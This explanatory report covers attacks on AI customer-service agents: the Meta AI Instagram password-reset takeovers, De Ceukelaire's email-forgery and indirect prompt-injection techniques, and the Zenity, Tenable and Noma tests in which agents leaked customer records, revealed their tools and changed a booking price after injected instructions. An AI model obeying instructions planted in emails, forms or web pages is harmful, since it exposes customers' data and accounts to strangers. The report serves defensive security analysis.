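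The larger figure comes from Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents. They write that the flaw affected roughly 34,000 accounts, that hackers breached 20,000 of these, and that more than 3,500 had their usernames taken over and changed. The 20,000 is evidently the number Meta gave the authorities. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. Attackers might have reset the passwords to these accounts but been unable to log in without a second factor, or the tool might have sent links that nobody opened. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* uses the larger number in its headline, but its text says that roughly 20,000 accounts were compromised.

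The 3,500 changed usernames suggest that the attackers wanted names they could sell. Short names, common forenames and country names sell for thousands of dollars in an underground market, and The Next Web reported that hackers were advertising apparently stolen ones on Telegram. The group behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, but nobody has verified this. If the internal figures are right, about one in six breached accounts lost its name. Their owners needed Meta to return the name as well as restore access to the account.

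### Whether anyone persuaded the model

Meta said in its letter that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was elsewhere. Andy Stone told the New York Times that some internal back-end checks had failed, "but it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) argued more broadly that the underlying problem is the chatbots themselves, which he called "not trustworthy enough for this application". He thought that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that many others remained and no single defence could stop them all.

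This was an ordinary software bug by the test described at the beginning, which replaces the model with a web form. If Meta had connected the same faulty code to a web form that asked for a username and an email address, a stranger who filled in both would have received the reset link.

The request in the video the attackers published was short and plain, with no forged message from the company and no long story about a stolen phone. Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) nevertheless classed the attack as prompt injection. Reuters compared it with an earlier case in which someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling a Tahoe for $1. The comparison is loose, because the dealership's chatbot had to produce an answer that no dealer would want, whereas the Instagram tool received the kind of request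 it was built to handle, but for the wrong person's account. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift described the problem more accurately when he told Reuters that Meta had given the model privileged actions without privileged access controls.

Meta's account is still not conclusive. The company is spending up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Reuters, so a bug in ordinary code is a less embarrassing explanation for it than an untrustworthy model. It has not released logs of the conversations, or said whether the model could see the addresses on file or had been instructed to refuse unfamiliar ones. If the model had those instructions and sent the links anyway, two protections failed, and Meta has reported only one of the failures. By saying "as intended", Meta also leaves out that its staff chose to let a chat with someone who had not logged in lead to a password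 reset with so few checks.

Schneier wrote on 4 June, the day before Meta's letter, and relied on TechCrunch's description of the video, so he couldn't have taken the separate code path into account. His general argument doesn't depend on it. The best reply came from a commenter on his post identified only as "anonymouse random", who argued that the interface the chatbot uses should send reset emails only to addresses the owner had set up securely beforehand, and that the model should have no direct access to the secret tokens that make a reset link work. With both restrictions in place, Schneier would still be right that nobody can block every tactic, but no tactic used on the model would get an attacker a reset link.

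His objection has more force when the owner has lost every address and phone number on file, a case the comparison can't handle. Somebody then has to weigh evidence such as a selfie or a story about an old mailbox. If a model does this, attackers can keep trying new stories on it, and no line of code separates the true ones from the false. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that such chatbots are as eager to help and as open to trickery as human support employees. The Next Web, by contrast, wrote that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. A company's procedure would normally require that, but criminals regularly deceive human helpdesks too.

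The public evidence favours Meta's account of what went wrong in April and May. It doesn't show that the model would have resisted a more persuasive attacker, because with the check missing, attackers didn't need to be more persuasive.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Reports also disagree about accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta said in its letter that the attacker could log in after the reset only if the owner had not enabled it. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method had failed against every account with two-factor authentication. Krebs concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

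Engadget, citing security researchers, reported that the chatbot made it easy to take over even accounts with two-factor authentication. Quartz (2026) wrote that attackers bypassed this protection by having the bot change the account's email address. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the changed address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication.

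Tangermann's wording suggests that the confusion may have arisen because such a takeover could involve two different codes. The recovery tool emailed one to the address the attacker had supplied, where he could read it. Instagram requests the other at login if the owner has set up a second factor, and that code is sent to the owner's phone or generated by an app on it. Someone who sees the attacker enter a code that works in the video may well mistake the emailed code for the second-factor code.

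The hackers' statement is the most convincing evidence, because they had no reason to understate what their method could do. Meta's figure of 20,225 includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether a few protected accounts were taken over in some other way.

The second factor probably kept attackers out of the accounts that had one, because the tool could change only the password. A recovery agent that can also remove registered devices, as some of the workplace products described earlier can, would not leave the owner that protection. Even with a second factor, an attacker could apparently still reset an account's password, and the owner's old password would then stop working.

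### Which product it was

In its letter, Meta names High Touch Support but doesn't mention the Meta AI support assistant, which it had been advertising since March. Most reporters treated the two as the same thing. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, for example, refers to both a flaw in Meta's support chatbot and a buggy recovery tool, and says Meta disabled the chatbot.

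There is good evidence that the advertised assistant and HTS are closely connected. In the video, as TechCrunch describes it, the hacker opens a chat with the "Meta AI Support Assistant". The advertised assistant was also meant to help people who were locked out of Instagram, which is the purpose Meta gives for HTS.

Meta's product information is harder to reconcile with the attacks. In March, the assistant could reset passwords on Facebook but not yet on Instagram. In September 2026, Meta's product page still listed the feature as "coming soon to Instagram", more than three months after attackers had used an AI tool to reset thousands of Instagram passwords. The page mentions account access help for logged-out users as a separate rollout, so the attackers may have used that feature.

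The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw make this more likely. Meta's staff agreed to pause one experiment, which they called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and to leave all products and other entry points available. In the letter to Nebraska, Meta promised to fix the check in "the Instagram recovery entry point". The simplest reading is that one support system had several entry points, including the chat behind Instagram's "forgot password" option, and that the missing comparison affected that one. HTS could then be an internal name for the system or for that entry point. Meta has not confirmed any of this.

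According to the internal documents, Meta paused a single experiment rather than withdrawing AI support from Instagram altogether. Its statement to Nebraska that it had disabled "the AI-assisted support tool" could be misread as referring to the advertised assistant.

### Getting an account back

Meta had introduced the assistant partly to answer an old complaint that users who lost their accounts could not reach a human. People who lost accounts through the recovery tool told 404 Media that they could not escalate the problem to a human. Krebs on Security quoted another security site, Cybersecguru, as saying that recovering a valuable account can take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

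Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, had a much better experience. She told Reuters that reinstating her account took about five to ten minutes. She had noticed repeated attempts to reset her password and posted publicly about the takeover while reporters were looking for victims. Few owners of stolen accounts have her knowledge or audience, so her case shows that a quick recovery was possible, but not how common it was.

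Meta first cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had generated, which stopped attackers with unused links. It then required a security check on every potentially affected account, so anyone already logged in had to authenticate again. Owners had to choose a new password through what Meta calls secure, verified channels, which it did not describe. These channels would have had to rely on contact details from before the takeover, because an attacker could have replaced the current ones.

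Meta's notice to users is dated 12 June, eight weeks after the first known misuse, and the Maine entry gives 19 June as the date of notification. In the notice, Meta apologised, gave an email address for questions, recommended two-factor authentication, and warned that the intruder might also have entered a linked Facebook or Threads account.

Meta says it does not know what information the intruders viewed, if any. They could have seen direct messages, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. That information remains useful to an intruder after the owner recovers the account, because some companies still accept a birth date as proof of identity. According to the Maine form, Meta offered no identity theft protection services.

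### What has happened since

Meta used the word "fixed" before it had repaired the code. On 1 June, Andy Stone said that the problem was over, but in its letter of 5 June Meta still described the repair in the future tense and made it a condition for relaunching the tool. By then, Meta had stopped the attacks by switching the tool off. Its notice of 12 June was the first Meta document to state both that the company had turned off the tool and that it had fixed the bug.

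Meta's account implies that it has been free to bring the tool back since mid-June. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have announced a relaunch. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a Swedish report from September, says that Meta still plans to extend its help with account access beyond the US and Canada, and the product page gives the same plan. Neither makes clear whether the paused Instagram chat is running again. Meta also promised a comprehensive review of similar recovery processes across its platforms but has apparently not published the results.

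The legal consequences also seem slight so far. Meta's notices to the attorneys general were disclosures and do not mean that any state opened an investigation. In June, ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a page from a site about class actions, described the incident and the kinds of data involved. No lawsuit over the takeovers, and no penalty or formal inquiry by a regulator in the US or Europe, appears to have become public by early October, although a complaint in a local court could easily have gone unnoticed.

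## Tests of customer service agents by email, chat and phone

Instagram's recovery tool sent password links to strangers because its software left out one comparison. The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire looked for similar gaps in other companies' support agents and presented his findings in August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Intigriti published a written version on 2 September. The firm runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws to them. According to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), the research earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends. De Ceukelaire did not use the usual scanning software and worked largely through email, chat windows and phone lines, which are open to any customer.

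### What the bounties show

The bounties are good evidence that at least some of the findings were real, because companies rarely pay for a flaw they can't confirm. It is hard to estimate from them how common such flaws are, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire leave most of the companies unnamed and don't say how many agents De Ceukelaire tested or how many he failed to exploit. The number of flaws can't be inferred from the total either. In 2024, Daniel, a 15-year-old researcher who signs with his first name, also earned more than $50,000 from a single flaw in Zendesk, which he reported to many of Zendesk's customers.

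Some of the examples describe real events, such as a documented case in which De Ceukelaire took over an account by guessing the answer to a phone line's security question. Others are illustrations, such as Twitter, which Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say they used only as an example of a company account that someone could steal. For several techniques, they don't make clear whether anyone tried them on a live system.

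Intigriti also has a commercial interest, since it sells bug bounty programmes and gains if companies believe their agents are insecure. The article ends by inviting readers to try these programmes, and De Ceukelaire is one of the firm's founding members. Intigriti also sponsored the Bug Bounty Village, the part of the conference where he spoke (Ayoub, 2026, *Bug Bytes #239*). However, readers don't have to rely on Intigriti's word for the mechanisms, because these follow from how email, web requests and phone lines work, and several have well-documented predecessors.

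### The name on an email

The sender of an email can put any address in the "From" line, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. But an agent that answers email has to work out whose account a message concerns, and the easiest way is to look up that address.

The mildest result involves chat transcripts. Most support chats offer to email the customer a copy of the conversation. If the chat accepts any address, a stranger can type a misleading message and have the company send it to someone else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would consider this minor. In one case, though, the chatbot also let customers continue the conversation by email and accepted the displayed sender address as genuine. De Ceukelaire used an email with a forged sender and a simple prompt to make it send the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address.

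Criminals had already found a simpler version that needs no language model. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) rapidly received thousands of notifications sent through Zendesk in the names of Zendesk customers such as Discord and The Washington Post, with subject lines chosen by the abusers. This was possible because those companies accepted support tickets without authentication. Confirming that a stranger can read mail at an address before sending their words there would help in both cases.

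Forging the sender's address does more harm if the agent can also read billing statements or edit a profile, because the attacker then gets the victim's permissions. The reply would normally go to the victim, but some agents also sent it to anyone copied in on the original message, so the attacker could receive it by copying himself in. Replying only to the address on file would have kept the data from him, although the agent might still have made a change he asked for.

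Receiving servers can detect many forgeries with three standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. DKIM adds a digital signature from a domain. An email can pass both checks for one domain while showing the reader another, so DMARC requires the domain in the visible sender address to match one that passed SPF or DKIM.

De Ceukelaire describes a way to bypass incomplete versions of this check with an email that names more than one sender. The mail system checks an address at the attacker's own domain, which passes. The agent then looks up the account for the victim's address, which is also in the message, and sends its answer to the attacker. To prevent this, the mail system should give the agent the one address it has verified, and the agent should use no other. Few honest customers send mail with two senders, so leaving such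 messages to support staff would add little work.

Even a complete authentication check does not prove that the customer wrote the request in an email. If the customer has switched on an out-of-office reply, their mail server answers incoming messages automatically, often repeating the subject line of the message it received. A stranger can therefore put words of their choosing into a properly signed email from the customer's mailbox. An agent can be set to ignore automatic replies, but the more general remedy is to treat an email only as a request and require a login or passcode before any privileged action. Intercom offers such a passcode as an option for customers who write by email.

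Quoted text causes a related problem because some support software splits an email at its quotation marks and displays the quoted parts as earlier turns of a conversation. In one of the article's examples, the attacker wrote both sides of such a conversation, including a reply in which the company appeared to approve a $4,200 refund, and the agent treated the refund as approved. A refund system that keeps its own record of approvals would have no approval on record for this refund. The talk also covered ways to mislead the people who review an agent's work, mainly by showing the reviewer and the agent different contents in the same message.

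Trusting the displayed sender of an email had caused a security problem at Zendesk before language models were involved. Zendesk used to let anyone copied in on an email reply see the whole ticket, the stored conversation with that customer. Daniel found that he could forge a reply from the customer, copy himself in, and read everything. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-49193* (2024), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's entry on this flaw, lists three causes: Zendesk used the list of copied-in addresses to grant access, its detection of forged mail was insufficient, and outsiders could predict each ticket's email address. It rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10.

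Zendesk first rejected Daniel's report because its bounty programme excluded email forgery. It confirmed a fix on 2 July 2024, about two months after he reported the flaw. Zendesk explained that it ran two spam filters and had relied on the one that gave his messages a low score, while the other gave them a very high one. It paid him nothing, on the grounds that he had told affected companies about the flaw.

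Zendesk (2025) later gave its customers a choice of protection levels for incoming mail, but companies could still turn sender authentication off. Zendesk removed that option for accounts opened from 18 June 2026, and scheduled 23 September to begin turning authentication on for existing accounts that had it off. The June change came before the DEF CON talk, so the talk can't have prompted it. Both groups of accounts get the "Minimal" level by default, which suspends only clear forgeries. It may well let through a message that legitimately passes authentication, such as an automatic reply.

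### One address, two readings

The attacker poses as the victim in the forged emails. De Ceukelaire also describes a flaw that lets attackers authenticate with their own address and still receive the victim's data.

The attack depends on a little-used feature of email addresses, which can include a comment that mail servers ignore on delivery. If Ben adds a comment to his own address, the mail still reaches him, and he can prove that he controls the mailbox. But the agent inserts the address exactly as Ben typed it into a web request to the customer database. The program that receives the request reads part of the comment as a second address. If that part contains Ana's address, the database may return Ana's profile to Ben.

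Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe this as a gap between two programs, neither of which is technically wrong. That description fits the mail server and perhaps the database, but whoever wrote the code in between made the well-known mistake of not encoding the customer's text before putting it into a web request. Encoding ensures that the receiving program treats the text as a single value. Programmers use parameterised queries in databases for the same reason.

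Encoding would have closed this gap, but a better design doesn't send the address at all. Once Ben has passed the identity check, the server can store his customer number with the session and look up only that number. Nothing he types afterwards can then change whose record the agent receives.

A similar mistake affected a company's discount offers, in what Ayoub and De Ceukelaire call a documented case. The agent used an offer number from the customer to build the location of a file. By supplying a different location, De Ceukelaire could make the agent read a file he had uploaded as his profile picture. The agent treated the discount code in that file as one of the company's own offers. Accepting only numbers in the expected format would have prevented this. Checking every discount against the company's records at checkout would also have blocked the code, because the company had never issued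 it.

### Limits that a new spelling or a new call resets

One agent in the talk did ask for proof before changing an account's phone number. The customer had to enter a code from an email, and the agent blocked further attempts after a few wrong guesses. But it counted guesses separately for each version of the email address as typed, so De Ceukelaire got three more guesses for the same account by adding a comment to the address.

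How far an attacker can take this depends first on the length of the code. Suppose there are *N* possible codes, that the code stays the same throughout, and that the attacker gets three guesses with each of *s* spellings. If he never repeats a guess, his chance of success is

3*s* / *N*

With 100 spellings, the attacker has a 0.03% chance of guessing a six-digit code. He needs about 167,000 for an even chance, or about 1,700 if the code has four digits. A program can generate that many spellings quickly, so the only obstacle may be the number of messages the agent will accept.

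Creating a new code for each attempt raises the attacker's work by only about 40%, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say it makes the trick futile. An attacker needs about 231,000 rounds for an even chance of success against fresh six-digit codes. The extra emails might, however, alert the owner. A limit on failed guesses per account would stop the guessing whether or not the codes change. The software must find the account before it can send a code, so it can count failed guesses against that account however the customer writes the address.

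A phone line can undo even a correct limit. Many companies have an automated phone system that offers callers a menu and takes spoken or keyed answers. De Ceukelaire found that such a line might give access to the same accounts as the chat but check callers differently, and that nothing necessarily stopped someone from hanging up and starting again. He describes three common checks:

- The system compares the caller's number with the number on the account. A caller can forge the displayed number, so this is the weakest of the three.
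- The system asks for facts such as a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number.
- The system emails a code to the account's address and asks the caller to read it back. This fails if callers can guess the code and the system doesn't create a new one for each call.

De Ceukelaire took over the account mentioned earlier by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number until he got them right. There are at most 10,000 possibilities. If a line allowed three guesses per call and each call took a minute, one caller could try them all in about 56 hours, and would need half that on average. An attacker who had bought leaked personal data might need only one call.

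To prevent this, a company has to count failures against the account across chat, phone and email together, and require equally good proof on every channel for the same privileged action. Otherwise an attacker can call instead, and the passcode in the chat mainly inconveniences honest customers. Protections can also differ within a single app. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays a claim by the vendor Rein Security that an unnamed retailer filtered messages to its assistant more strictly in the chat than in the search field.

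The phone systems in De Ceukelaire's research follow menus, so his results don't show how a language model would behave on the phone. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, a poster by Zhang at the same conference, presents a tool for studying this by placing real calls to voice agents, speaking attack scenarios to them and examining transcripts of their answers. The poster's abstract gives no success rates.

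### A mailbox that receives other companies' codes

A company's support address may receive password reset codes as well as customer emails, for example if someone at the company once used it to open a social network account. An agent that reads the whole mailbox also reads those codes.

De Ceukelaire's scenario combines this with indirect prompt injection. The attacker poses as the social network and sends the mailbox a short, harmless-looking message with a request about the network's next email. When he starts a genuine password reset, the agent follows the earlier request and sends the code to a server he controls. He then controls the company's public account and can write to all its followers.

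The attack as described works only if the mail system accepts a forged sender, the agent carries an instruction over from one email to another, and the agent can contact a web address that a stranger chose. A company could stop it by preventing any one of these. It could also leave the agent unchanged and move its own accounts to a mailbox that no agent reads, and protect them with a second factor other than email. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire expect the method to work on any agent with similar capabilities, but they don't report that De Ceukelaire took over any company account this way.

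They also describe a variant that targets a person using the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser to draft an email reply. Hidden text in the incoming message makes the assistant put a confidential code into the reply's address details, and a copy goes to the attacker. De Ceukelaire reported this to Google, which marked it "Won't Fix".

The idea of obtaining confirmation emails through a helpdesk predates these agents. De Ceukelaire published it in 2017 under the name Ticket Trick. At the time, the workplace chat program Slack let companies admit anyone who could receive mail at the company's domain, on the assumption that only employees could. The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017) describes two ways helpdesks made this assumption false.

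At GitLab, a service for software developers, any user could create a project and get an address at GitLab's own domain for reporting problems by email. Messages sent to that address appeared in the user's project. De Ceukelaire used his address to join GitLab's internal Slack. The second way used help centres that let people register without verifying their email address. At the video site Vimeo, he registered under the address that Slack used to send confirmation emails. The help centre then showed him messages from that address as his own support tickets, so he could join Vimeo's Slack too. Vimeo paid him $2,000. He told De Cremer (2017), in *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter*, that he had earned more than $20,000 in total from the Ticket Trick.

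GitLab responded by making its Slack invitation-only. Slack added a random part to the address it sends confirmations from, so that nobody could sign up with that address in advance. De Ceukelaire recommended that companies receive customers' tickets at a separate domain, which LinkedIn and GitHub already did. Microsoft, whose workplace network Yammer had the same weakness, told The Next Web that the technique was not a security vulnerability.

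Slack's protection worked for its own emails, but Slack later let people log in with an Apple or Google account, and those companies sent their confirmation emails from fixed addresses. Zendesk blocked Google's address but not Apple's. Using his forged replies, Daniel could therefore read Apple's confirmation code in a company's Zendesk tickets and then log in to its Slack through Apple. He says he repeated this at hundreds of companies before he began reporting it to them. As part of its fix, Zendesk began holding back Apple's confirmation emails.

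Daniel's method also depended on sequential ticket numbers. He could open a ticket, see its number, and know roughly what number Apple's message would have. A technique in the 2026 talk also relies on predictable ticket addresses. An attacker sends one email to a long range of them, planting an instruction in every open conversation the email reaches. Random ticket addresses, like the ones Slack adopted for its confirmations, would prevent both techniques.

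### Help pages that visitors can edit

A support agent usually answers factual questions from the company's help pages. A program called a crawler periodically visits the pages and stores them as short passages. When a customer asks a question, the software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the company update the agent's answers by editing a page, without retraining the model.

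If the crawler collects everything on the company's domain, the agent can repeat false claims that visitors post there. In De Ceukelaire's example, a visitor comments in the company's forum about a discount code that doesn't exist. After the crawler's next visit, the agent offers customers that code and cites the comment as its source. In the support staff's console, the citation looks like a citation of any internal document.

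An invented discount does limited damage, since the checkout should refuse it, but the agent has still presented the visitor's claim as the company's own. The same method could presumably give customers a false phone number for the support line, and a customer who called it would have good reason to trust whoever answered. To prevent this, the company can limit the crawler to a list of official pages. If it wants the agent to use the forum as well, it can store the author with each passage and have the software tell customers when an answer came from another visitor.

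Excluding the forum isn't always enough, because many websites also give each user a profile page whose address contains the username. De Ceukelaire points out that some sites let people choose a name identical to an address that crawlers fetch automatically on every visit, such as the site's index of its pages. The crawler then treats the user's profile as official material. He gave such a profile an instruction that would take effect only when a customer typed a certain phrase, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal it.

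The profile could also direct the crawler to addresses on the company's internal network, which outsiders can't reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery, and it can reveal private systems. The website should reserve the names its crawler uses, and the crawler should refuse internal addresses.

### Which faults need a language model

The test from the Instagram case, replacing the model with a web form or a scripted program, also helps to sort these findings.

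| Fault | Without a language model | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the displayed sender | Exposed Zendesk tickets in 2024 | An email can lead directly to a tool call |
| Reading one address in two ways | Works in any web service with the same code | A way to reach that code from a conversation |
| Counting guesses by spelling | Works on an ordinary login page | Nothing essential |
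| Weak checks on the phone line | Worked on a menu system | Nothing |
| Codes in a shared mailbox | Opened companies' Slack in 2017 and 2024 | The attacker no longer has to read the tickets himself |
| Comments among the help pages | A search page could show the comment as a comment | The agent repeats it as fact, or obeys it |

The first four are ordinary faults that programmers can fix completely. In the last two, outsiders' text and confidential codes end up in the same place as the company's own material, which is an old fault. The new problem is that the agent may follow an instruction it finds there, which no search page or ticket list would do. The out-of-office reply belongs with these two, because in practice only a program that can act on free text would treat a subject line as an instruction.

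An old fault that never mattered before can become harmful when a company connects an agent to the faulty system. Suppose that a company's customer database has always misread unusual addresses. When only support staff queried it, they would probably have corrected an odd-looking address or asked the customer to spell it again. Once an agent is connected, the database receives the address exactly as a stranger typed it. Because the database itself hasn't changed, the company's engineers may see no reason to test it again.

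A company that tests its new agent only by trying to trick the model could therefore miss most of what De Ceukelaire found. The security startup Codewall claims to have found an extreme case at a recruiting platform in March 2026. Codewall says it had already gained administrator access through ordinary login faults, yet the voice agent's safeguards held through 28 rounds of conversation. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports this account and notes that nobody has verified it independently.

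## Customer service agents connected to sales and customer records

An employee in sales or customer service can now build a support agent without a programmer. With Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the employee can describe the job in plain English, pick the agent's tools from a menu and connect it to the company's customer database.

Three security firms, Zenity, Tenable and Noma Security, tested agents on Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025, and each extracted customer data or showed how an attacker could. All three have a commercial interest in such findings. Zenity's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* page advertises protection for these agents, Tenable's account of its test ends with a link to its own product, and Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. But Microsoft and Salesforce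 fixed the flaws that Zenity and Noma reported, and Tenable describes its set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

### Who builds the agent and whose login it uses

The builder starts by writing instructions on what the agent is for and how it should behave. She then adds knowledge sources (files or pages the agent can search) and tools, such as those for fetching customer records or sending email. Finally, she chooses what triggers the agent, such as a visitor's message in a web chat or a new email in an inbox. An agent triggered by email may do its whole job without any employee seeing it.

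An internal agent can use the login of the employee it serves, as Microsoft's Employee Self-Service agent does. A customer usually has no login to the database, so the agent must use one that someone stored when connecting the tool, either the builder's own or a service account. If that login belongs to a sales manager who can open every customer account, the agent can open every customer account for anyone who writes to it.

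This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, and no-code software makes it easy to create one without noticing. An employee who picks a ready-made tool called "get records" may never consider which rows it should be allowed to return, a decision an engineer has to make when writing a database query. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* advises builders to limit an agent's access to what its task needs, but they can only follow this advice if they know what data the stored login can access.

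A builder can also open an agent to the public without deciding who may use it. According to *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a review by another security vendor, Adversa AI, Copilot Studio does not require visitors to sign in to a web chat by default. That is reasonable for an agent that holds nothing private. Microsoft describes one called Mia, on the website of the phone retailer mobilezone, that asks customers what they pay for their current subscription and searches for offers that might suit them. Mia could do this without seeing customer records. Leaving the chat open to everyone becomes a security risk when a builder gives such an agent a tool that reads private records.

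Zenity says the average enterprise develops about 2,600 agents. That is a vendor's figure, but most security teams could not examine even 260 agents one by one.

### Customer records by return of email

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients sent requests for work to an inbox. The agent read each new email, looked up the client's previous projects, worked out which consultant should handle the request, and emailed that consultant the relevant background.

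The first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent that Zenity built. The copy read an inbox that accepted mail from anyone. It had a file listing which employee looked after each account, and tools for fetching Salesforce records and sending email. The Salesforce database was a test environment, according to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025). Zenity therefore did not attack McKinsey's own agent or any real client's data, and McKinsey may have had safeguards that the copy lacked.

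Zenity describes four emails, each of which posed as instructions to the agent:

1. The first asked for the names of its knowledge sources. The agent replied with the name of the file of account owners.
2. The second asked for its tools. The agent listed the Salesforce and email tools, along with an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses behind the scenes.
3. The third asked for the contents of the file, and the agent sent all of it, about ten rows.
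4. The fourth told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the attacker. The agent sent dozens.

No employee had to open, click or approve anything. The first two replies gave the attacker the names he used in the last two emails, though the replies look harmless because a list of tools contains no customer data.

In the test reported in the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the agent sent as many records as would fit in one email. Zenity describes this as the exfiltration of the company's "entire CRM" (customer relationship management system, a database of customers and sales), but estimates that the agent could leak only about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, copying 50,000 records would take 500 emails to an outsider, which someone monitoring outgoing mail might notice, though an attacker who wanted one particular customer's details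 would need only one email.

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, said that developers often filter an agent's inputs and outputs but put no filter between the model and its tools (reported in SC World's *Black Hat*, 2025). A very simple filter there would have stopped this attack. The agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so its email tool never needed to accept an address outside the company. If the tool had refused outside addresses, the fourth email could still have fooled the model, but the attacker would have received nothing.

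Zenity advises specifying exactly which email addresses can trigger the agent. That works for an internal inbox, but a customer service inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

### What the count of 3,500 agents includes

Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, wrote in his newsletter issue *Pwn the Enterprise* that the firm had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Zenity found them using public information and powerpwn, a tool for attacking Microsoft's business software. Bargury didn't claim that Zenity had tried its attack on each agent, or say how many could read private records. According to Mitchell's article, however, Zenity warned that over 3,500 agents "remain wide open" to similar attacks.

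The figure is better read as a count of the agents Zenity could find from outside. Some of them probably resemble Mia and have little to disclose. The search may also have missed agents that have no web page and only read an inbox, like the McKinsey example. The number of vulnerable agents could therefore be well below 3,500 or above it.

### Microsoft's fix and what Zenity infers about it

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated it critical, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000 four days later. When Zenity repeated its attack, the emails no longer worked.

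Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity infers from its own testing that the fix is mainly a classifier, a program that recognises text resembling an attack and keeps it away from the agent. This is plausible, but Zenity could only see that its emails failed and had to guess why. Bargury told the Black Hat audience that an attacker could get around the fix by rewording the instructions. *AgentFlayer* says the same but gives no example of a reworded email that got through, so the claim was still a prediction.

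The prediction was reasonable because the builder's choices, such as an inbox open to everyone and an email tool that can write to anyone, had not changed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, too many of which it considers overhyped, but calls this one "sobering reading" for anyone planning to introduce such agents.

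### A booking agent that let customers set the price

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes an agent that Tenable built for a fictitious travel company. The agent could make a booking, send the customer a summary and change details such as the dates or the number of guests. The bookings, with invented names and card numbers, were in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions, and at first it refused to list its tools. It complied when the researchers presented the request as part of its instructions.

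Tenable's researchers got the card data simply by asking for several bookings at once. The agent looked up bookings by number, and Tenable had deliberately given it a tool called "get item" instead of "get items" so that a customer could view only one booking at a time. When the researchers asked for bookings 23 to 25, the model called the tool once for each and returned all three customers' card details in a single message. Restricting each call to one booking did not limit how many bookings a customer could see, because the model can make as many calls as the software permits.

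Even strictly limiting Tenable's agent to one booking at a time would not have protected customers, because the agent could not check whether a booking belonged to the person asking for it. A stranger could have asked for booking 23 and then booking 24. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* says that attackers could bypass identity checks. If Tenable's instructions included such a check, the model itself performed it.

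The researchers got the free trip through the tool for editing bookings. Customers needed it to change their dates, but it could write to every field, including the price. The researchers told the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0, and it did. At a real company, a payment system that calculated the price itself would still have charged the full amount.

Tenable attributes both results to prompt injection, although it also says that the request for several bookings involved "no tricks, no hacks". A web form with the same powers would also have shown any booking to anyone who typed in its number, and let customers change what they owed. Early online shops let customers change prices in this way, because they stored them in the order form on the customer's own computer. Training a model to recognise prompt injection would not prevent the card leak, since a request for booking 24 looks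 the same whether or not the sender made the booking.

Tenable recommends limiting the agent to specific fields and, where necessary, splitting up the data. An agent that changes travel dates does not need card numbers, so they should not be in a list it can read. Tenable mentions no fix by Microsoft, and there may have been nothing to fix, because the tools did what their settings allowed. Tenable built the agent it attacked, so the test shows what a careless builder can produce, but not how many real builders are that careless.

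### An instruction in a sales form

An attacker can target the agent without talking to it. Many companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a public form for potential customers, such as visitors to a conference stand. Salesforce stores each entry as a sales record called a lead.

Noma Security found an indirect prompt injection attack, which it named ForcedLeak, on Agentforce agents. An attacker could put instructions for the agent in a form for sales leads. The instructions had no effect until an employee, doing routine work, asked the agent to deal with that lead. The agent then read and followed them, collecting data from other records.

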